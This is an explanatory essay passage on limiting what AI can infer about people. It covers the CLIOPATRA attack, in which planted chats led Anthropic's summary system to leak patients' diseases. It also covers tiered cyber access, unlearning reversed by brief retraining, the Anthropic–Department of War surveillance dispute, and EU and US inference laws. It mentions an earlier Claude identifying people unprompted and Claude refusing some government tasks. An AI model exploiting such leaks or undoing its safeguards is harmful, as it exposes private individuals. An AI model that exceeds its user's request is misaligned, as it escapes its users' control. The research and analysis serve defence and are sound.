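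Developers can also try to learn from chats by summarising them. Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, uses one model to describe each chat without personal details. The system then groups similar chats and discards small groups. A second model summarises each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for private information.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a copy of this system on artificial medical chats mixed with real conversations. The simulated attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the collection. In up to 65% of cases the attacker learned the patient's disease from the summaries, with almost no wrong answers. The model that checked the summaries missed major leaks. Discarding small groups didn't help enough either, because the attacker's own chats could make a group large enough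 to keep without hiding the patient.

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was and described improvements it was exploring. It later hired outside testers, who could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider outsiders who plant chats. They also note that Anthropic began giving external researchers access to the system in August 2026 and published some of the summaries.

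The attack succeeded less often as the number of chats grew, and an attacker might have to plant millions of chats in a real service. That requirement makes the attack much less practical, but it is a weaker assurance than a formal guarantee like differential privacy, which Annamalai and colleagues consider necessary.

### Tiered access to cybersecurity tools

Identity checks let a developer judge the person as well as the request. They are especially useful in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program can either fix it or exploit it. Developers disagree about how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified individuals to its programme, while only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

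OpenAI's programme is now part of Daybreak, its set of security products, and has two tiers above ordinary access. The table shows what each tier allowed in late 2026, according to OpenAI.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
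| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual refusals | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Suppose a freelance programmer finds malware on her own server and wants a model to analyse it. She needs a paid account, a physical security key and an identity check that includes showing a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. If OpenAI approves her for Blue, she can switch Daybreak on for a request, and GPT-6 Sol will refuse less often.

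GPT-6.2 Astra will still apply its usual refusals, because only the Red tier reduces them on that model, and she can't apply for Red as an individual. A safeguard outside the model may also block or reroute a request, whatever her tier. She may test only systems she owns or has permission to test, and she can't resell her access or build it into a product for customers.

An identity check can confirm who applied for access, but someone else may use that access later. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model on a customer's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI's physical keys make it harder to take over an individual's account. For GPT-6 Cyber, the company also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key should be useless elsewhere.

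OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Daybreak also isn't available in every region, so some honest researchers can't apply.

Access for biology is narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Their researchers get more detailed answers on subjects with both harmful and beneficial uses, but the models still block help with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme does not reduce that friction for scientists at laboratories without an agreement, even if their research is harmless.

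Anthropic was already vetting some users in 2025, through a manual process more informal than today's, and letting them use models without the classifiers that check answers. Claude Fable 5.2, its current public model, and Claude Mythos 5.2, its restricted one, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public version therefore still has the dangerous abilities, and someone who gets past its safeguards can use them.

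### Unlearning and removable capabilities

Capability-side controls are meant to make the public version of a model unable to infer protected facts. One such method, unlearning, trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while preserving its other abilities. Unlearning costs much less than training a new model on filtered data, but it has worked poorly so far.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning erases knowledge or only hides it. After unlearning, they retrained models on some of the supposedly erased facts, then tested them on other facts from the same subject that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning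 for AI Safety*, took models treated with a leading unlearning method and restored most of their hazardous abilities by retraining them on ten unrelated examples.

Knowledge that stays hidden in a model after unlearning is a serious problem if users can retrain the model. It matters less if the model stays on the developer's servers, where unlearning can still hinder someone who gets past the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing the data before training gives longer-lasting protection than unlearning.

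Roland and colleagues' removable modules combine some of the durability of filtering with the flexibility of tiered access. If only vetted laboratories got a model's virology module, someone who bypassed the public version's refusals would gain little, because that version would contain little knowledge of virology.

The developer has to choose the sensitive subjects before training, though. The public version could still use papers that someone pastes into the prompt, and someone who stole a vetted laboratory's login details could use the full version.

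Removing a capability from a model can also make it less useful to legitimate users. A classifier can learn to allow a medical student's question about a virus and block a request to modify one. But if the knowledge needed for both is in the same module, removing that module makes the model worse at both.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these controls work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, logs, volume limits or identity checks. Refusal training and unlearning change the weights, so their effects remain in the downloaded copy, but the user can undo them by retraining the model.

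Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mainly on filtering the training data, or on removing a sensitive module from the published weights and keeping the complete version on their own servers. These measures stop working once someone with the missing data retrains the model, as Maiwald and colleagues did cheaply with protein models.

One company's access rules also become less useful when another publishes an equally capable model without them. People with bad intentions can download the other model, while researchers who follow the rules have to prove who they are. Access rules can still help in cybersecurity by delaying attackers, because defenders can use the time to repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools. A delay gives less lasting protection against a method for making a weapon, unless people use the time to develop a vaccine or another defence.

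## Laws and contracts that restrict the inference and not the data

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, publicly disputed a use restriction in a contract. Anthropic's terms barred the Department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. US law lets agencies buy detailed records of Americans' lives without a warrant and sets few limits on using AI to analyse those records.

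### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Many of these records come from phone apps. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes how data brokers pay app developers to include code that sends them a phone's location. Other brokers collect locations from the automated auctions that sell advertising space. An auction may send a phone's advertising ID and coordinates to many bidders, who can keep them even if they lose. Venntel, a broker that has advertised data on hundreds of millions of devices, has sold phone locations to US border and immigration agencies.

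*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* involved location records that police had made companies hand over. Neither case decided whether agencies may buy such records, and Resch found no court that had squarely decided that question. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. Its analysts needed internal permission to search the records of phones in the United States, and had received it five times in two and a half years. This requirement was also a use restriction, but the agency had set it for itself and could presumably relax it.

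Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, compares these purchases to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord can't consent to a police search of a tenant's home, while a broker is selling its own copy of the records, often to anyone who will pay. Kagan's objection in *Chatrie* is a better argument against the purchases. She objected to the government having access to everyone's past movements, and a purchased database gives it much the same access.

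In January 2022 a panel of government advisers reported to the Director of National Intelligence that commercially available information covered nearly everyone. Much of it was so sensitive that agencies could once have obtained it only by targeting a particular person, if at all. The panel also warned that buyers can often re-identify anonymised records by combining them with other purchased data. It asked agencies to catalogue what they bought and adopt standards for handling it, but did not recommend that they stop buying it.

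ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a filing in support of Anthropic, argues that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed much of that gap. The House passed it 219 to 199, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, but the Senate never voted on it.

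In 2026 a bipartisan group tried again with the Government Surveillance Reform Act, during a fight over renewing Section 702, a foreign intelligence surveillance law. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June without enacting the bill's limits on purchases.

### "Any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to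 remove most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained why the company would not rely on the word "lawful". Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei wrote on 26 February that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. Judge Ginsburg had made the same argument about a month of GPS tracking, but Amodei applied it to purchased data, which no court has clearly protected.

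Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In Ko and colleagues' tests, an earlier Claude model often identified people without being asked to, which is some evidence for this worry.

The Department replied that it had no such plans. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesman as saying the Department has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The two sides probably meant different things by surveillance. If all such surveillance were illegal, a clause allowing only lawful uses would already exclude it, and Anthropic's extra term would not restrict the Department any further. But under the Department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities, information that anyone can get "by subscription or purchase" counts as publicly available, so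 an analyst might build a detailed profile from purchased records without doing anything the Department would call surveillance.

The Department had a better argument about who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the military. Voters can remove the officials who direct the armed forces, but they have no say over a supplier's terms. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would be impractical during an operation.

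Outside experts disagreed. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security called it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thought that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write these rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the Pentagon already had adequate policies and blamed the dispute on personalities and politics.

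OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Axios reported that the agreement did not explicitly prohibit using purchased data. OpenAI then said it would add a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking through commercially acquired personal data. On paper, this term covers the records that worried Amodei. But it depends on the user's intent, so it may not cover an analyst who searches purchased data for foreign agents and learns a great deal about Americans in the process.

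### Two rulings about a refused term

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to concede, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The measures relied on different statutes, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and misused the supply-chain statute. She did not decide whether the surveillance that Anthropic feared would be legal. She also did not require the Department to accept Anthropic's terms, since both sides agreed that it could choose another supplier.

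*Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) points out that the ruling also left open whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are protected speech. A company in Anthropic's position can therefore complain publicly about losing a contract over a use restriction, but it has no right to keep the contract. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the decision.

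The second ruling reached the opposite result. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Department's supply chain under a 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had acted because the company refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

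On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on a use restriction could lose work as a subcontractor as well as its own contracts with the Department, and few suppliers would take that risk for a term they can't enforce.

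### Terms that the supplier can't check

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see the Department's prompts, so Lin described the terms as "a purely contractual limit". The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If the Department had broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report.

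The Department, by contrast, worried that it could not tell what Anthropic had trained the model to do. Government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Department to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to incidents in which restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. At least one of these incidents happened simply because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts.

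Unlike a contract term, a model's trained refusal works without the customer's cooperation. But a request to merge two tables of purchased records looks the same whether the people in them are suspected spies or protesters.

Outside auditors could check a customer's use, but they might miss a small number of violations. Suppose an agency runs 100,000 queries a year and an auditor reads a random 2% of them. If ten queries serve a forbidden purpose, the auditor has only an 18% chance of reading any of the ten. A single query might also look harmless without the other nine, so the auditor faces the same aggregation problem as a classifier that checks one answer at a time.

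Legislators, unlike a supplier, can bind every company in a market and give regulators the power to demand records and impose fines. Some laws in the European Union and Washington State now apply to what someone infers, or could infer, from data.

### A spouse's name as sensitive data

The GDPR gives extra protection to personal data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, among other kinds. Organisations may process such data only under narrow exceptions. A spouse's name is not on the list, but it can reveal information that is. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and a state ethics commission published much of this online. Anyone who read that a man had a partner with a man's name could infer his sexual orientation.

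In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data, even if a reader has to compare or deduce something to learn it. In October 2024 the Court also treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even if the buyer is only probably the person taking them.

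These rulings recognise that deleting the sensitive column isn't enough, but the Court has not set a threshold for how strong the inference must be. Suppose 1% of a shop's customers have coeliac disease, and 60% of them buy gluten-free bread, compared with 6% of other customers. The chance that a buyer of gluten-free bread has the disease is then

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.06) ≈ 9%

The purchase makes the disease about nine times as likely, but about ten in eleven buyers don't have it. If a ninefold increase is enough to reveal a fact about health, then supermarkets hold health data on nearly everyone. If the inference must be more likely right than wrong, this purchase doesn't count, although a year of the same customer's purchases might. As under the EU's test for personal data, better models could change the legal status of records a shop already holds.

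A leaked draft of the European Commission's November 2025 amendments would have narrowed the rule by limiting the extra protection for most of these categories to data that directly reveal a trait. The Commission left that change out of the published proposal, but included an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets despite a developer's efforts to keep them out. EU legislators were still considering the amendments in November 2026.

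### Europe's bans on inferring emotions and traits

The ruling in C-184/20 restricts the handling of data from which someone could infer a trait, while the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some inferences directly. Article 5 prohibits the use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces or voices, "to deduce or infer" their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

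The emotion ban is narrower than its wording suggests, because under the Commission's guidelines it covers only inferences from biometric data. A call centre may not use software to detect unhappy employees from their voices, but the ban does not cover software that does this from transcripts of the same calls. The ban on inferring political opinions is also limited to biometric data, so it does not cover a model that infers them from someone's posts. Staab and colleagues showed that models can infer many personal attributes from text alone. A ban on an inference can therefore still depend on the type of input, and an employer can get round it by switching inputs.

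Bans like these are easiest to enforce against specialised products, because a regulator can read a brochure for emotion-detection software or ask the vendor for a demonstration. But a manager could also give a general-purpose model a recording of a meeting and ask who seemed unhappy. The manager would not need to buy or install an emotion detector, so a regulator would have to see the prompts to know that the model had been used this way.

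### Health facts that a company has inferred

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers a health fact once a company has inferred it. Its definition of consumer health data includes information that links a person to a health condition and is "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information". The Act mentions "inferred" data and machine learning.

For example, a shop's record that someone bought unscented lotion and vitamins is usually not health data. But if the shop uses such purchases to score how likely each customer is to be pregnant, the score is health data, as the state's attorney general has confirmed. The shop then generally needs the customer's consent, unless the score is necessary for something the customer requested. To sell the score, it needs the customer's signed authorisation. Both customers and the attorney general can enforce these rules in court.

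This approach covers less data than C-184/20, because the shop's ordinary receipts stay outside the law until someone uses them to infer a health fact. That makes it less burdensome, but enforcing it requires someone to find out that the shop calculated the score. The Act also bans most geofences within 2,000 feet of a health facility, where such inferences are easy, if the purpose is to track patients, collect their health data or send them advertisements about their health.

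| Rule | Operative words | What brings data or conduct under the rule | Important exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court read it in C-184/20 | "liable to disclose indirectly" | Someone could infer a sensitive trait from the data | National security |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | "to infer emotions"; "to deduce or infer" | Someone uses an AI system to make a listed inference | Inferences from ordinary text; systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
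| Washington's My Health My Data Act | "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" | A company uses other data to link a person to a health condition | Government agencies, and contractors processing data for them |

In the dispute over Claude, the exclusions in the last column mean that none of the three laws would have restricted the Department of War's intelligence analysts, even if all three had applied to the department. Limits on those analysts would have to come from American law on government surveillance, which currently has few rules on what agencies may infer from data they have bought.

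### Solove on use, harm and risk

The law professor Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that legislators should stop giving special protection to listed kinds of data. Analysts can infer sensitive facts from so many other facts that legislators must either account for inference and treat nearly all personal data as sensitive, or ignore it and protect very little. The lists also leave out data that can do serious harm. They usually omit home addresses, for example, which are what stalkers most want. Solove would instead regulate data according to how people use it and how much harm or risk that use creates.

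His criticism of the lists is convincing, and the coeliac example shows how quickly they expand. What should replace them is less clear. A hospital can check whether a file contains a diagnosis but may not be able to predict which future uses of it will be harmful. Categories like the one Kagan protected in *Chatrie* may therefore be worth keeping for police, who have to decide quickly about records they haven't examined. A company planning a new advertising product has more time to assess the risks.

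Solove's approach also handles harmless uses of sensitive data better. A researcher who studies whether a drug works differently in different ethnic groups needs data on ethnicity, and a lender may need the same data to check whether its model discriminates. A rule about harm can allow both uses and still forbid an employer from using the data to reject applicants.

### A right to reasonable inferences

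Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more specific rule in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European data protection law gave people much more control over the data they supplied than over the conclusions others drew from that data. In a 2014 case, for instance, the Court of Justice held that an immigration official's legal analysis of an applicant's situation was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were.

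Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such inferences, an organisation would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

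People could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

Suppose a lender wants to reject applicants whose phones are often active at 3 a.m., because its model links this to missed payments. The lender might well pass the third test if the correlation held up in new data. It would have more trouble with the first two, since the pattern also fits night-shift nurses and parents of newborns, and many people would consider their sleeping hours none of a lender's business.

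The first two tests will probably matter more as models improve. A right against unreliable inferences protects people from being misjudged, but a person hiding an illness is worse off if the inference is correct. Only a judgment that the inference is unacceptable even when accurate would protect them. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal allows for this judgment but leaves it to regulators and courts, so organisations might not know for years which inferences are acceptable.

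The Court of Justice has since moved slightly toward their view. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. SCHUFA could therefore no longer treat the lender as the only decision-maker, and people gained some rights against the agency that made the inference.

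### Breaches that nobody sees

A rule against an inference is hard to enforce because drawing the inference may leave no trace. A police force that illegally obtains phone records usually has to ask a company for them, and the company keeps a copy of the request. An analyst who already has the records can work out who attends a mosque without asking anyone. If the analyst never writes the conclusion down, even a complete audit of the files may not find it.

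Acting on an inference is easier to detect than making it. Employers rarely admit to rejecting applicants because they are pregnant, but if a company rejects pregnant applicants much more often than others with the same qualifications, courts can treat the pattern as evidence. A use restriction should therefore work best when it covers decisions that leave records and affect many people, such as decisions about loans, insurance and jobs. It will work less well against surveillance, because the targets may never learn that anyone profiled them.

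AI could make some breaches easier to detect, because an analyst who uses a company's model leaves a log of prompts. But the log helps only if someone independent can read it. Anthropic couldn't read the logs in the dispute over Claude, and the monitoring systems described in the last section show how reluctant other customers are to allow such access.

Penalties also deter only people who can be found and have something to lose. An insurer may obey a ban on inferring illness because a fine could cost it millions, but an anonymous stalker has less reason to obey. Making a weapon is already a serious crime in most countries, and one person who ignores that law can do enormous harm, so a use restriction can supplement a filter on hazardous knowledge but can't replace it.

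### Speech and research

In the United States, restrictions on how data is used must also survive the First Amendment. Vermont barred drug companies from using pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers and others could still use the same records. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and objected that Vermont had singled out one group of speakers and one purpose.

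Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed the sale or disclosure of the records only in a few well-justified circumstances. A broad limit on who gets the data may therefore be easier to defend in court than a ban on one disfavoured use, which is a problem for anyone who prefers use restrictions because they are narrow. Laws about how a lender decides or whom an employer hires are safer, since they regulate conduct and restrict speech only incidentally.

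A 2019 French law lets anyone read published court decisions but bans reusing the names of judges and clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The penalty can be up to five years in prison. The law was meant to protect judges from pressure and to keep lawyers from trying to pick a favourable court, but it can also stop a researcher from finding out whether some asylum judges reject nearly every applicant. This seems a bad use of a ban on inferences, because the data are public and the inference is about how officials use public power.

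Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. A ban with no exceptions would have threatened security researchers like those who re-identified Netflix subscribers. The Act gives such researchers a defence if they were testing the protection in the public interest, did not intend to cause harm, and reported the result to the regulator or the organisation without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours.
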